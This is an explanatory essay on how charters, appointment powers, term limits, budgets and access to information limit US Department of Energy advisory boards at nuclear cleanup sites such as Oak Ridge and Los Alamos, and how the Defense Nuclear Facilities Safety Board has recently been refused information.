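# Advisory boards with limited remits as outside review of hazardous technology

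## What an advisory board at a hazardous site is

An advisory board at a hazardous site is a standing group of residents or experts that advises the agency or company responsible for the site. The agency or company is free to reject the advice. French nuclear sites have had such boards since 1977. In 1994 the US Department of Energy (DOE) set up its own at sites where it is cleaning up after decades of nuclear weapons work.

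One of the American boards meets in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, close to three large industrial sites with waste dating back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its routine meeting on 11 March 2026 lasted fifty minutes. Sixteen of the twenty members attended, in person or by Zoom, according to the Oak Ridge Site Specific Advisory Board's *Approved March 11, 2026, Full Board Monthly Meeting Minutes* (2026). Two DOE officials who manage the board also attended, along with liaisons from Tennessee's environment department and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), staff from the company that carries out much of the cleanup, and two members of the public.

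Most of it was a talk by Michael Vestal, of DOE's local cleanup office, about where the rubble and contaminated soil go. DOE first tries to recycle or reuse a material. If it can't, it tries the ordinary landfills on the site, then a special landfill for lightly contaminated soil and debris. It ships whatever is left to other states or to commercial sites. The special landfill is about 86 percent full, more than 200 buildings still have to come down, and DOE is building a second such landfill.

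Then the members asked questions. One asked whether groundwater at the new landfill was behaving as expected, and Vestal said that levels seemed to be falling, though he did not yet have the data. Another asked whether anyone had sued over the project, but Vestal had no information. Harold Conner asked how the private nuclear companies now moving into the area would affect DOE's waste facilities. Abby Hill, a DOE official, replied that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, would regulate those companies and their waste. Luther Gibson, a former chair of the board, had sent written comments. The members nominated officers, and the chair later certified the minutes as accurate.

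Two months later, on 13 May, the members approved *Recommendation 260* (2026), which made seven requests about the new landfill. The requests included at least two years with both the old and new landfills open, more direct contact with the nearest neighbourhoods, and a pipe to carry contaminated water that trucks now haul away. The chair sent the document to Erik Olds, DOE's cleanup manager at Oak Ridge, with copies to state and federal regulators and local officials, and asked for an answer by 15 July. Olds answered on 29 June in the Oak Ridge Office of Environmental Management's *Response to the Oak Ridge Site Specific Advisory Board Letter Recommendation 260* (2026). He wrote that DOE's existing plans already covered most of the points, but he agreed to have the project team evaluate the proposed pipe.

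### Sponsor, operator, charter and remit

DOE is the board's sponsor, the body that set it up and receives its advice. The operator, which may be a different body, runs the hazardous site. At Oak Ridge, the contractor United Cleanup Oak Ridge does much of the demolition and waste disposal, according to *Advisory Boards Meet at Hanford Site for EM Updates* (2026) in the board's newsletter. So when members question a DOE official, they are often asking about another organization's work.

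A charter is the document that creates a board and states its duties, membership, funding and duration. The Department of Energy uses a single charter for eight local boards, including those at Hanford in Washington State and Savannah River in South Carolina. A board's remit is the set of questions on which it may advise. *EM Site-Specific Advisory Board*, the department's public description of the boards, lists cleanup, waste, surplus buildings, future land use, long-term care of the sites, risk assessment and communications. Members may advise on these "at the request of" the senior official in Washington, D.C., or the local site managers. Conner's question about private companies was near the limit of this remit, which helps explain why he got a short answer.

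### Advising, regulating, auditing and directing

People who come across an advisory board for the first time tend to credit it with powers that belong to other bodies.

Unlike an advisory board, a regulator can give orders. At Hanford, the most contaminated of the DOE sites, the state regulator is renewing a permit that sets standards for storing, treating and disposing of dangerous waste. The draft covers 52 groups of waste sites and facilities, and the state can enforce it, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Ecology seeks comment on major permit for Hanford Nuclear Site* (2026). The papers for Oak Ridge's May meeting, in the Oak Ridge Site Specific Advisory Board's *Monthly Meeting* (2026), show the same difference on a smaller scale. Their log of official letters shows that the EPA and the state each approved a change to a milestone for the new landfill in March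 and April. The board's officers received a notice that the letters had arrived.

An auditor checks an organisation against a standard and reports what it finds. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recently audited staffing in DOE's cleanup programme. Cary reported in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* that the GAO found DOE's federal workforce at Hanford had fallen from 305 to 209 in one fiscal year, and that 59 vacant posts across the programme were of high concern because they were key to safety. Like an advisory board, the GAO cannot make DOE hire anyone, but it has a legal right to see an agency's records, and advisory boards have no comparable right.

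The members of an advisory board do not run its sponsor and are not responsible for what the sponsor does. The board therefore has little besides its name in common with a company's board of directors. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest commitments and are legally accountable for how they do so.

A public hearing also collects outside opinion, and of the four it is the easiest to confuse with a board meeting, but it has no standing members. Washington State is taking comments on the Hanford permit from June to October 2026, with hearings near the end of that period. The draft permit incorporates more than 5,000 comments from an earlier round in 2012, but the people who wrote them had no continuing role. The Oak Ridge board, by contrast, first discussed the need for a new landfill in December 2010 and made recommendations about it in 2011, 2014, 2016, 2018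 and 2026. Its members changed over that time, but the board could list its earlier requests and DOE's reply to one of them, and ask again.

### Community boards and expert boards

The Oak Ridge board is a community board, whose members represent the people who live or work near the hazard. The eight DOE boards together have about 160 volunteers, by their chairs' count. The sponsor of an expert board chooses members for their technical or professional knowledge. DOE's Secretary of Energy Advisory Board is an expert board that meets quarterly and advises the head of the department on subjects from energy policy to basic research. *DOE Names New Members to Secretary of Energy Advisory Board* (Edwards, 2026) lists the 20 people who joined in July, including the chief executive of a large electricity company and the finance chief of Chevron. Despite its members' seniority, the board's role is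 "solely advisory", like that of the volunteers at Oak Ridge.

The two kinds overlap. Gibson, the former chair who wrote to the Oak Ridge board in March, had worked for DOE's contractors there for forty years. In France, the local commissions mix the two kinds on purpose. *Local Liaison Committees and National Association of Local Liaison Committees* (Baudé, Gadbois and colleagues, 2009) describes four groups of members: elected politicians, who hold the majority; business, farming and trade union representatives; environmental organisations; and "qualified personalities", who may be nuclear specialists but may also be lawyers or good writers. The plant operator and the nuclear safety authority attend without a vote.

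The two kinds of board are credible on different questions, though. Residents can say what traffic, noise or risk the neighbours will put up with, and engineers can say whether a liner is likely to leak. A sponsor that puts either question to the wrong kind of board will get sincere advice of limited use.

### What US law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 governs federal advisory boards in the United States. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) write in their overview for lawmakers, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, that Congress passed the act because advisory groups had multiplied and did not work consistently or transparently. Agencies reported 1,021 committees under the act in fiscal year 2023, and boards at hazardous sites are a small share of them.

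The act applies to groups that the President or a federal agency sets up or uses to get advice, with exceptions such as groups made up entirely of federal employees. It does not cover a board that a company convenes for its own purposes. The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2024) contains five relevant requirements for covered groups.

- **A filed charter.** A board may not meet until the charter is on file with the head of the agency and the relevant committees of Congress. The charter must give the board's objectives and scope, its duties, the official to whom it reports, the expected number of meetings and the yearly cost.
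- **A federal officer.** A government employee must call or approve every meeting, approve the agenda and attend. That officer can also adjourn the meeting on judging that the public interest requires it.
- **Balanced membership.** The members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in relation to the work the board has to do.
- **Open meetings.** The agency must announce meetings in advance, let the public attend and submit statements, and make minutes and papers available. It may close part of a meeting on certain legal grounds, but only with written reasons.
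- **Renewal every two years.** A board that an agency created lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. Congress can set a different term for a board that it creates itself.

The open-meeting rule can be quite generous in practice. The Oak Ridge Office of Environmental Management's *ORSSAB Meeting* (2026) invited the public to attend the May meeting in person or by Zoom, and said that written comments would be passed to the members if received at least two working days ahead.

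An agency that wants to create a new board on its own authority must also explain why it could not get the same result by other means, such as a public hearing. Congress was plainly worried about having too many committees. It also limited their power. Under the act, only federal officials decide what to do about a board's advice, unless a statute or presidential directive provides otherwise.

The rules do more to make a board's work public than to make the board independent. A member of the public can find out what the Oak Ridge board discussed, who was there and what it recommended. But an employee of the sponsor approves the agenda, and the sponsor decides every two years whether the board continues. FACA also does not require an agency such as DOE to answer a local board, or specify how it should. DOE has its own policy on this, in the Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board's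 *Policies Desk Reference* (2022), which says local offices should try to reply in writing within 90 days.

### From Fessenheim to the US cleanup boards

In the 1970s residents and local politicians at Fessenheim, in the Rhine plain, opposed a planned nuclear power station. They could not stop it, but in 1977 they obtained a commission to monitor it, the first in France. Other towns copied the idea, and in December 1981 the prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, issued a circular encouraging such commissions at all important nuclear facilities without making them compulsory. France had about 30 by 2001.

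In the United States, the NRC set up an advisory panel in 1980 on the cleanup at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania power station where a reactor had partly melted down the year before. DOE's cleanup boards followed in May 1994. Eight remain, and five others have closed, including those at Rocky Flats in Colorado and Fernald in Ohio. Some closed because the cleanup or the board's task was finished, and some because the board had become less effective. In August 2026 DOE announced a new structure for the Hanford board to improve contact with "those who live closest" (Department of Energy, *DOE Strengthens Hanford Advisory Board, Empowers Local Community*, 2026). However, Cary reported in *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that local groups would lose their right to nominate members.

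### Why sponsors limit the remit

Sponsors defend a limited remit partly on grounds of focus, which is a better argument than it may sound because board members have little time. The agenda for Oak Ridge's May meeting gave DOE thirty minutes to present its budget priorities, the public fifteen minutes to comment, and the members ten minutes to deal with two recommendations, one of them the seven requests about the landfill. Committees could prepare outside the meeting, but members are unpaid and meet one evening a month, so they could not look into everything at a large nuclear site. Under DOE's policy guide, boards may have a facilitator to help members "maintain focus", and local offices should spend money for technical help on work that complements what DOE and the regulators already do, without duplicating it.

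The other ground is that some decisions belong to another body. Hill gave Conner this kind of answer, and it had some force, since the NRC can license and inspect private nuclear companies and the Oak Ridge board can do neither. But the argument works only while the other body is actually dealing with the question. Gibson's written comments the same evening suggested that the division between the NRC and DOE was less clear. He wrote that one fuel company, Standard Nuclear, planned to bring facilities at Oak Ridge back under DOE's jurisdiction, and then use DOE's authorisation to make an NRC licence easier to get. If he was right, part of the new private industry would answer to DOE, at least for a while, and a board confined to cleanup would probably still have had no clear standing to discuss it.

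The main worry about limited remits is that a sponsor who sets the boundary can leave awkward questions outside it and still point to the board as proof that it listens. This is called fig-leaf participation, meaning consultation that makes a decision look open to influence when it is not. The Congressional Research Service's *Creating a Federal Advisory Committee in the Executive Branch* lists taking a controversial choice out of "a highly charged political arena" as one possible reason for creating a committee. That might make discussion of the subject calmer, or it might just suppress it.

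Members themselves see the risk that a board will only pass on official information. Gibson complained in his comments that some people cared less about how DOE told the public what it wanted them to hear than about whether it would engage with them more deeply. The French commissions have often said they fear being "just a cog in the machine", as Baudé and colleagues put it, passing along whatever the operator and the safety authority chose to give them. Some commissions got beyond this role by asking questions before anyone offered them information, and by going to other sources when the answers did not satisfy them.

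## How a charter limits what a board may review

The U.S. Department of Energy filed the current charter for its eight boards with Congress on 31 March 2026. Legally, the eight are a single board, the Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board (EM SSAB), and the groups at Oak Ridge, Hanford and elsewhere are its "local site chapters". The *Advisory Board Charter* limits what the board may review indirectly, through which part of the department a subject belongs to, who has to ask for the advice, who receives it and how long the board lasts. None of its thirteen short clauses forbids a subject by name.

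### The charter clause by clause

Clause 3 confines the board to "issues affecting the EM program". EM is the Office of Environmental Management, the cleanup office of the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE), and it shares many sites with other parts of the department. Weapons work, for example, belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). DOE's *Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board Policies Desk Reference* (2022) keeps a local board's mission the same whichever office is the site's landlord. NNSA therefore cannot shut a board at a weapons site out of cleanup, but the board gains no say over the site's other work.

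The same clause describes the advice as "community-based" and as coming "from a community perspective". Neither phrase was in an earlier charter, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Environmental Management Site-Specific Advisory Board*, archived in October 2012. An official could use the new wording to set aside a technical objection as the wrong kind of advice, especially since members need no expertise under clause 11. At the meetings described below, though, members asked many technical questions and officials usually answered them.

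Clause 3 also makes advice depend on a request, although the drafting is loose. Its first sentence covers the local boards' advice on cleanup issues in general and doesn't mention a request. Its second allows advice on particular activities "at the request of the Assistant Secretary or Field Managers", meaning the head of EM in Washington and the managers of its local offices. On a strict reading, members can't give advice until one of these officials asks for it.

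In practice, the Department of Energy (DOE) sets most of a board's business through an annual work plan. Under the 2022 guide, the local office drafts the plan, headquarters agrees to it, and the local office gives final approval and should then pay for the work. DOE's web page also says the department must ask for advice well before its own deadlines. The charter doesn't require this, so a manager could ask for nothing all year without violating it.

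Under Clause 4 of the charter, the board's duties are "solely advisory in nature". The charter does not require officials to reply to the board's recommendations or to wait for the board to meet before making a decision.

Clause 5 specifies who receives the board's advice. The board reports to the Assistant Secretary and to "any other DOE EM official" whom the Assistant Secretary picks. The phrase in the earlier charter was "any other DOE official". The added "EM" matters at a site that EM shares with other DOE offices. Under the old wording, the head of EM could have directed a board's advice to a manager on the weapons side, but now the official recipient has to work for EM. A chair can still send copies to anyone, as the Oak Ridge chair did with Recommendation 260, but those recipients have no role under the charter.

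Under clause 12, a federal officer has to approve each subcommittee. A subcommittee may draft advice only "within the scope of the Board", and it may not work independently or send anything to DOE itself. Three members who find a problem therefore have to persuade the full board before they can formally raise it. There is a decent reason for this, since subcommittees do not have to follow FACA's rules on public notice as long as the full board debates their drafts. If they could write to DOE directly, a handful of people could give official advice without the public knowing.

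Clause 9 describes the board's duration as "continuing in nature", but clause 10 ends the board two years after the filing date unless DOE renews the charter. The current deadline is 31 March 2028. DOE has renewed the charter every two years since 1996. All eight local boards depend on this charter, so a lapse would stop all of them on the same day.

The charter also affects how much a board can do before it expires. The earlier version called for each local board to meet about six to twelve times a year. Clause 8 now lets DOE call the boards together monthly "or less frequently", with no minimum. The estimated yearly cost of all the local boards combined has fallen from about $4.4 million, with ten full-time staff, to about $2.9 million, with four. The expected membership also fell, from about 200 to 160, so part of the saving may reflect smaller boards.

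A local board with a valid charter can also be forced to stop work, because FACA requires a federal officer at every meeting. The board for Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, lost its officer in early 2025 and could do very little for some months, though its remit had not changed. Its chair, Patricio Pacheco, told the other chairs that it had to cancel its March meeting, according to EM SSAB's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2025). The minutes of the Northern New Mexico Citizens' Advisory Board (2025) record that he told members in May that the subcommittees had been unable to meet either. An officer from headquarters stood in so that the full board could meet online.

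### Risk assessment leaves the list and budgets join it

The list of topics in Clause 3 has changed several times, and the table compares four versions. "Named as an extra" means that the topic appears only in a sentence after the main list, among other things that officials may ask the board about.

| Topic | Charter archived in 2012 | Policy guide, 2022 | Current web page | Charter filed in 2026 |
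|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Listed | Named as an extra | Listed | Not named |
| Budget priorities | Not named | Named as an extra | Not named | Listed |
| Cleanup standards | Listed | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Cleanup science and technology | Listed | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Nuclear materials | Listed, if outside the weapons stockpile | Listed | Listed | Not named |
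| Communications | Not named | Named as an extra | Listed | Listed |
| Catch-all wording | "any other EM project or issue" | "any EM program components" | None | "any EM program activities" |

The 2026 charter still allows DOE's boards to discuss risk. It introduces its list of topics with "such as", so they are examples of a wider category, "any EM program activities". If EM assesses the risk from a contaminated site, that assessment is one of its activities, and an official may ask a board about it.

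The omission could still matter in an argument. Under the earlier charter, a member who wanted to discuss risk could point to the words "risk assessment and management". Now the member has to argue that the general phrase covers risk, and has to convince an official who may prefer to talk about something else. The loss of "clean-up standards" might have a similar effect. Residents could reasonably disagree with engineers about how clean the ground has to be, and "clean-up activities" covers that question less clearly.

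Adding budgets to the charter's list of subjects probably changed less than it appears to, because boards were already advising on them. Santistevan (2012) reports in *The Role of the Environmental Management Site Specific Advisory Board* that the Los Alamos board sent DOE a recommendation on the cleanup budget in 2011, when the earlier charter did not list the subject. Removing risk from the list may also change little in practice. In July 2025 the Los Alamos board still had a Risk Evaluation and Management Subcommittee, whose chair ran that month's board meeting. It would be worth watching whether such subcommittees survive under the new charter.

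The web page is a smaller, avoidable problem. It states that it follows the charter, but it lists risk assessment, which is outside the boards' remit, and omits budgets, which are within it. A resident who reads the page before deciding whether to join a board will misunderstand what the board may review.

### When officials rule a topic out of scope

Officials do sometimes tell members that a subject lies outside their scope. Two examples in the minutes are both fairly mild.

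In May 2024 the leaders of the local boards met in Chillicothe, Ohio, where Juan Uribe of DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy spoke about finding communities willing to store spent fuel from civilian reactors. EM SSAB's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2024) records that before he began, Kelly Snyder, the federal officer responsible for all eight boards, told the meeting that his talk was outside EM's scope but had links to sites where EM works. The members asked Uribe what would happen if nobody volunteered, why the government was looking for temporary storage when it needed permanent storage, and how much fuel there was, which he put at roughly 90,000 metric tons.

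Snyder's ruling did not stop anyone from hearing or asking about the subject. It would have mattered more if the chairs had wanted to make a recommendation, because the programme belonged to an office they do not advise.

The other example comes from Los Alamos, where a state official briefed the board in July 2025 on several subjects, including the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in south-eastern New Mexico. The plant takes transuranic waste, which contains plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium. During questions, Ellie Gilbertson, the deputy manager of EM's Los Alamos office, reminded members that their scope was northern New Mexico, not the south, according to the minutes of the Northern New Mexico Citizens' Advisory Board (2025). The minutes do not record what prompted her reminder, but it was most likely the repository.

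The charter doesn't divide New Mexico geographically, so Gilbertson's limit presumably follows from each local board serving one site. The limit is awkward for this board because much of the waste at Los Alamos is supposed to end up at the repository in the south of the state. In 2011 the board made three recommendations for faster shipments of transuranic waste from Area G, a storage and disposal area at the laboratory, and two of them named the repository. Later in the July 2025 meeting, members were still asking when they would get to visit it.

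Open rulings like these may be uncommon because officials can deal with scope earlier, when they approve the agenda. At the chairs' meeting in April 2025, Susan Coleman of the Hanford board asked whether local boards would get any relief from headquarters' review and approval of their agendas. Snyder replied that the reviews helped new officials get to know the programme after a change of administration, and that she expected them to ease with time. Under the 2022 guide, headquarters may also review presentations before a local board hears them. The minutes do not show officials using either power to remove an awkward topic, but they would not record a topic that never reached the agenda.

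### Four questions at Los Alamos

Los Alamos is a good test of the charter because cleanup and weapons production happen side by side there, under different parts of the Department of Energy. The Office of Environmental Management handles old contamination through a contractor, N3B. The National Nuclear Security Administration is responsible for weapons production, including plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The local board dates from 1997 and advises on monitoring, remediation, waste management and long-term stewardship, according to the Northern New Mexico Citizens' Advisory Board's *About Us*. A meeting notice from the U.S. Department of Energy (2020) gives a looser list of topics, ending with "and related activities".

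Clause 3 covers "clean-up activities", so the board can clearly review what DOE should clean up first. DOE has to set priorities between two plumes of contaminated groundwater beneath the laboratory. One contains chromium and is about a quarter of a mile from the nearest municipal well. The other contains RDX, an explosive, and is about 2.8 miles from the nearest such well. EM and the state regulator have agreed to give priority to the chromium, and the board could disagree without exceeding its remit.

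Even within the board's remit, the laboratory's other work can affect cleanup decisions. In June 2025 EM told the state that it was deferring cleanup of Material Disposal Area C, an old disposal site, because the laboratory still had active operations there. The regulator replied that the site did not qualify for deferral and that it had already refused a similar request in 2023. The board may advise on the deferral because EM made the decision, but it has no standing to ask whether the laboratory needs to keep using the area.

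The 2026 charter names "budget priorities", so the board may also advise on how DOE spends the cleanup budget. EM requested $280 million for Los Alamos for fiscal year 2025, and members could argue that more of it should go to groundwater or to shipping waste. The charter would give them less support if they argued that DOE should pay for more cleanup by making fewer pits, because that would be advice about NNSA's budget too. Members may also have to advise on priorities without seeing the figures until the administration has settled them. When Jessica Kunkle, the manager of EM's Los Alamos office, briefed the board in May 2025, the budget request for the following year was still under embargo.

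The charter excludes the question of how many plutonium pits the laboratory should make each year, for two reasons. Pit production is not an EM activity under clause 3, and nobody who could change the rate is an official recipient of the board's advice under clause 5. An NNSA manager attended the July 2025 meeting, but attending did not make him an official recipient.

The board has come close to the subject of pit production. At the May 2025 meeting, Pacheco told members that NNSA would prepare an environmental impact statement on it, and gave them the times of two online public meetings. The minutes record no discussion of the statement, and no official had to rule it out. In March 2026, the Northern New Mexico Citizens' Advisory Board's own presentation, *NNMCAB LANL Legacy Cleanup* (2026), described the process for cleaning up old waste sites. Two months later there was a public hearing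 in Santa Fe on the draft impact statement, publicised by Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety, a local campaign group. Board members could attend such a hearing like anyone else, but under DOE's guide they normally speak in public for themselves and not for the board, so their comments would not carry whatever influence the board has.

**What should DOE do with the new waste from making pits?** This is the hardest of the four questions, and the charter does not make clear whether the board may review it. Clause 3 covers "waste management and disposition", and the charter never uses the word "legacy". But the clause covers waste only as part of EM's programme, and N3B's contract is for cleaning up old waste. Old and new waste are already handled separately in some respects. In May 2025, a member asked whether the laboratory sent waste to DOE's site in Nevada, and N3B's Brian Clayman answered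 that the laboratory did but his company did not.

The members' best argument would start with disposal. The repository in the south is part of EM's budget, and in April 2025 a senior EM official, Greg Sosson, told the chairs that it supports national security work as well as cleanup. If new waste from pit production competes with old waste for trucks or space, the old waste may have to stay at Los Alamos longer, which would affect the EM programme however the charter is read. The board also set a precedent of sorts in 2011, when it advised against choosing Los Alamos as a disposal site for a category of radioactive waste called Greater-Than-Class-C. That decision concerned waste that would come to the site in future as well as what was already there.

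An official who did not want the board to discuss the waste could say that it belongs to the weapons programme while it is at Los Alamos, and that it is outside the board's area once it leaves for the repository in southern New Mexico. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but together they would prevent the board from ever asking about the waste.

The charter's lack of clarity about whether the board may discuss new waste seems a more serious fault than its exclusion of pit production. Residents who care about the rate of production know to go to NNSA or Congress. A member who wants to discuss new waste might spend months trying to find out whether the board may do so, and the people who decide would also have to answer the member's question about the waste. DOE could easily fix this by adding a question for the board to the work plan about how new waste is likely to affect the removal of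 old waste.

### Clear objectives and narrow ones

Some research bears on the argument that a limited remit keeps volunteers focused. Pearce and Rosener (1985) found that clear objectives made advisory panels more productive but were only weakly related to the panels' impact. A later report on the lessons of the Three Mile Island panel reviewed their finding.

The finding gives DOE part of what it needs, because members who know what they are supposed to produce will probably produce more of it. But it offers much less support to a sponsor who wants better decisions and not just more recommendations.

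The number of recommendations a board makes can be a poor measure of its effect, as the record at Los Alamos shows. The board made nine recommendations in 2011, a lot for unpaid members, and three of them were the requests for faster shipments from Area G. The title of the third request referred to "new urgency", so circumstances may have changed during the year, but the first two requests may also have achieved little. Either way, the count of nine is little evidence of what DOE did differently. In April 2025 Pacheco reported that the board had no work plan for the year and was waiting for feedback on recommendations it had already submitted, two problems that the charter's list of topics did not help solve.

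The finding is also about clear objectives, which are different from narrow ones. The phrase "related activities" in the 2020 notice is narrow enough to exclude pit production, but it leaves members unsure whether they may review most other things. A request for yearly advice on whether new waste will delay the removal of old waste would involve two parts of the department, but every member would understand what to do.

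## Who picks the members and what they are allowed to see

A charter that clearly allowed the Los Alamos board to discuss new waste from pit production would help only if some members wanted to raise the subject and could find out how much waste to expect. That depends on who appoints the members, how large the board's budget is and which documents they can see. A sponsor that controls these things can keep a board from examining a subject without removing it from the board's remit.

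### Who appoints the members

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) appoints every member of the eight cleanup boards it sponsors. Its 2026 charter for the boards lets the Assistant Secretary who runs the cleanup programme appoint and remove the members, who number about 160. The charter doesn't specify grounds for removal or provide a right of appeal. Most members must live or work in counties near the cleanup, and DOE must aim for a balance of local viewpoints when it recruits. People who work for the cleanup contractors may join, but their employer or union can't pay them for serving, and DOE doesn't pay any members.

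The two-year term probably matters more than the power to remove a member, because using that power would be embarrassing. Members who want to stay need a review and a new appointment every two years, and the office they have been advising, and perhaps criticising, decides the result.

State, local and tribal governments get no vote on the board. DOE may invite them to name liaisons, who can join the discussion but can't lead the board or count towards its quorum. Formally, a tribal government beside a site has less say on the board than one volunteer member. Denying a vote is easier to defend for a state that also regulates the cleanup, because the state can give DOE orders and has little need to vote on advice.

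Outside groups can also nominate the members, as local organisations did at Hanford until DOE ended the practice in 2026. The sponsor then can't replace a member for becoming too hostile, and an environmental group can replace its representative if that person grows too close to the sponsor. But somebody has to decide which groups get a seat, and residents who belong to no group may have nobody to nominate them.

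In a third model, the law establishes the board's seats. Congress created the five-seat Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to advise DOE on safety at its nuclear weapons sites, including the parts under cleanup. The President names the members with the Senate's consent, and they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, according to vLex's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*. DOE has no formal role in choosing them.

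The law did not make anyone fill the seats, though. The safety board has lacked its three-member quorum since January 2025. Shetty (2025) reported in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* that acting chairman Thomas Summers finished his term that October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member. Malone attributed the empty seats to both the Trump and Biden administrations in *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction*.

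Lee has a doctorate in nuclear engineering and health physics and more than 30 years' experience, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum*. She spent two decades of that in leadership roles at DOE's Savannah River National Laboratory. In a field this specialised, many people who know enough to review the sponsor will have worked for it, whoever appoints them.

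### Term limits

Members of the DOE cleanup boards may serve at most six years. The boards have about 160 seats in total, so they must find at least 26 or 27 new members a year, or about three per board.

There is a reasonable case for the term limit. Members who spend years in briefings with the same officials may come to see the site as those officials do. A few veterans can also dominate meetings and put newcomers off, and without a limit they might keep their seats for decades.

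However, a cleanup can last longer than six years. The Oak Ridge board's recommendations about its new landfill span fifteen years, and a member who joined at the start and served six years would have left before the last two were made. Officials leave too, but their files and paid colleagues remain. At Hanford, where DOE has lost many of its federal staff, a long-serving volunteer might remember an old promise better than anyone in the office that made it.

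The charter lets a local DOE manager ask to keep a member beyond the six-year limit only after a thorough search has found no viable replacement. A board's best-informed member can therefore stay if nobody else wants to join, but has to leave if the board is popular. The exception would be more useful if it depended on what the member knew.

A single six-year term would be a better rule than three renewable terms. Turnover would be about the same, and no member would need the sponsor's approval to stay. But volunteers may not want to commit to six years, and a board would find it harder to drop a member who never attended.

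Former members can still help, as Luther Gibson does at Oak Ridge by writing comments. The charter also lets members of the public join subcommittees if the board's federal officer agrees, though they can't lead one.

### What $2.9 million a year buys

The charter's cost estimate averages roughly $365,000 for each of the eight boards. About $563,000 of the total pays for four federal employees, and another $2.27 million covers federal travel, meetings, administration and contractors. Another $89,000 or so reimburses members, most likely for travel, at about $550 each.

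None of this money is set aside for engineers or scientists who work for the members. The contractor costs may include some outside technical help, which DOE's policy guide allows, but the local DOE office controls that money. Members therefore learn most of what they know about a site from DOE and its contractors. Site tours are useful, but the host chooses the stops. In May 2026, for example, the Nevada board toured the Nevada National Security Site, a former nuclear test site, where members "viewed progress firsthand" (Department of Energy, 2026) and saw a building being demolished.

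Congress gave the safety board $42 million for fiscal year 2026, more than fourteen times the cost of the eight cleanup boards. The safety board has about 130 employees, according to the campaign group SRS Watch's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026), and posts resident inspectors at some sites.

Its staff can find things that a volunteer on a bus tour would probably miss. For example, DNFSB (2026) reported that DOE's local office in Nevada had told its contractor to redraw the site boundary used to calculate radiation doses, so that it took in neighbouring land controlled by the Air Force. Moving a boundary outwards generally lowers the calculated dose to people outside it in an accident, even though the site is no safer. The local office also told the contractor to make sure that the Air Force could keep the public out and protect people in an emergency, so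 the change may have been justified.

Independent staff also keep working when the sponsor's staff can't. When government funding lapsed in fiscal year 2026, NNSA, the weapons side of DOE, sent most of its federal employees home while its contractors carried on with nuclear work. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board kept watching the sites and afterwards wrote to the Secretary of Energy about what it had seen (DNFSB, 2026).

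A community board can draw on some of this expertise. Safety-board staff met the Nevada board on 15 April 2026, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). The next day the staff met the DOE field office's lawyer because the office had begun refusing them information.

### The safety board loses access

Congress gave the safety board unusually strong rights to information. According to the GAO, accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had led lawmakers to doubt that DOE could keep its weapons plants safe without outside oversight. The safety board can't give DOE orders, but the law requires the Secretary of Energy to give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. In a letter to the Secretary on 29 April, DNFSB (2026) noted only two grounds for refusal: the person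 asking lacks a security clearance, or doesn't need the access for their work.

DOE had tested the safety board's access rights before. In May 2018 it adopted a new policy on dealing with the board, and the board's staff soon had trouble getting documents about a worker's complaint and about the plutonium facility at Los Alamos. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that DOE officials denied changing their approach to safety at a hearing that August. Congress then tightened the law through the defence act for fiscal year 2020, and DOE and the board signed an agreement on access in February 2022.

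This worked for a while. DOE refused nothing in the first half of 2022, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022), and DNFSB (2025) reported no refusals for the first half of 2025. But by January 2026 answers were arriving late, DNFSB (2026) told Congress, although the Secretary had not formally refused anything.

In its next report to Congress, on 10 July, DNFSB (2026) listed eight outright refusals in six months, all from NNSA, and called its problems with access the most significant in its history.

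| What the safety board wanted | What NNSA did or said |
|---|---|
| To listen to a regular safety call between NNSA and its sites | Said the call was for its own staff and contractors, and sent the slides |
| Reports from two senior managers in Nevada, and notices of facilities starting up | Stopped them without notice, then sent them with parts blacked out |
| A schedule of work on safety documents in Nevada | Stopped it without notice, then sent one with parts blacked out |
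| Weekly highlights from Y-12, a weapons plant at Oak Ridge | Said they contained deliberations and undecided matters |
| To observe planning meetings on buildings and equipment | Said the plans were undecided and mostly concerned other kinds of facility |
| Technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles weapons | Said the reviews were for internal use |
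| To observe meetings on subcritical experiments, which test nuclear material without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction | Said it had decided, after an internal review, not to invite the safety board |
| The schedule for those experiments | Said it went beyond the safety board's mission |

The report also listed 17 "constructive denials", meaning requests and required reports that DOE had left unanswered for so long that the safety board counted them as refused. One concerned electrical testers at Pantex. The safety board's staff had asked for 33 documents about the testers because a faulty one could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. NNSA held two meetings on the subject, then paused its help on 11 March while it considered whether the review was within the safety board's jurisdiction. It had not answered by July, and the review could not go ahead.

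Delaying information can do as much harm as refusing to share it. In December 2025 the safety board was due to receive a list of DOE regulations that might be allowed to expire. It never received the list, and in May 2026 DOE issued a rule adding expiry dates to several regulations. The safety board could still comment, but only after DOE had acted.

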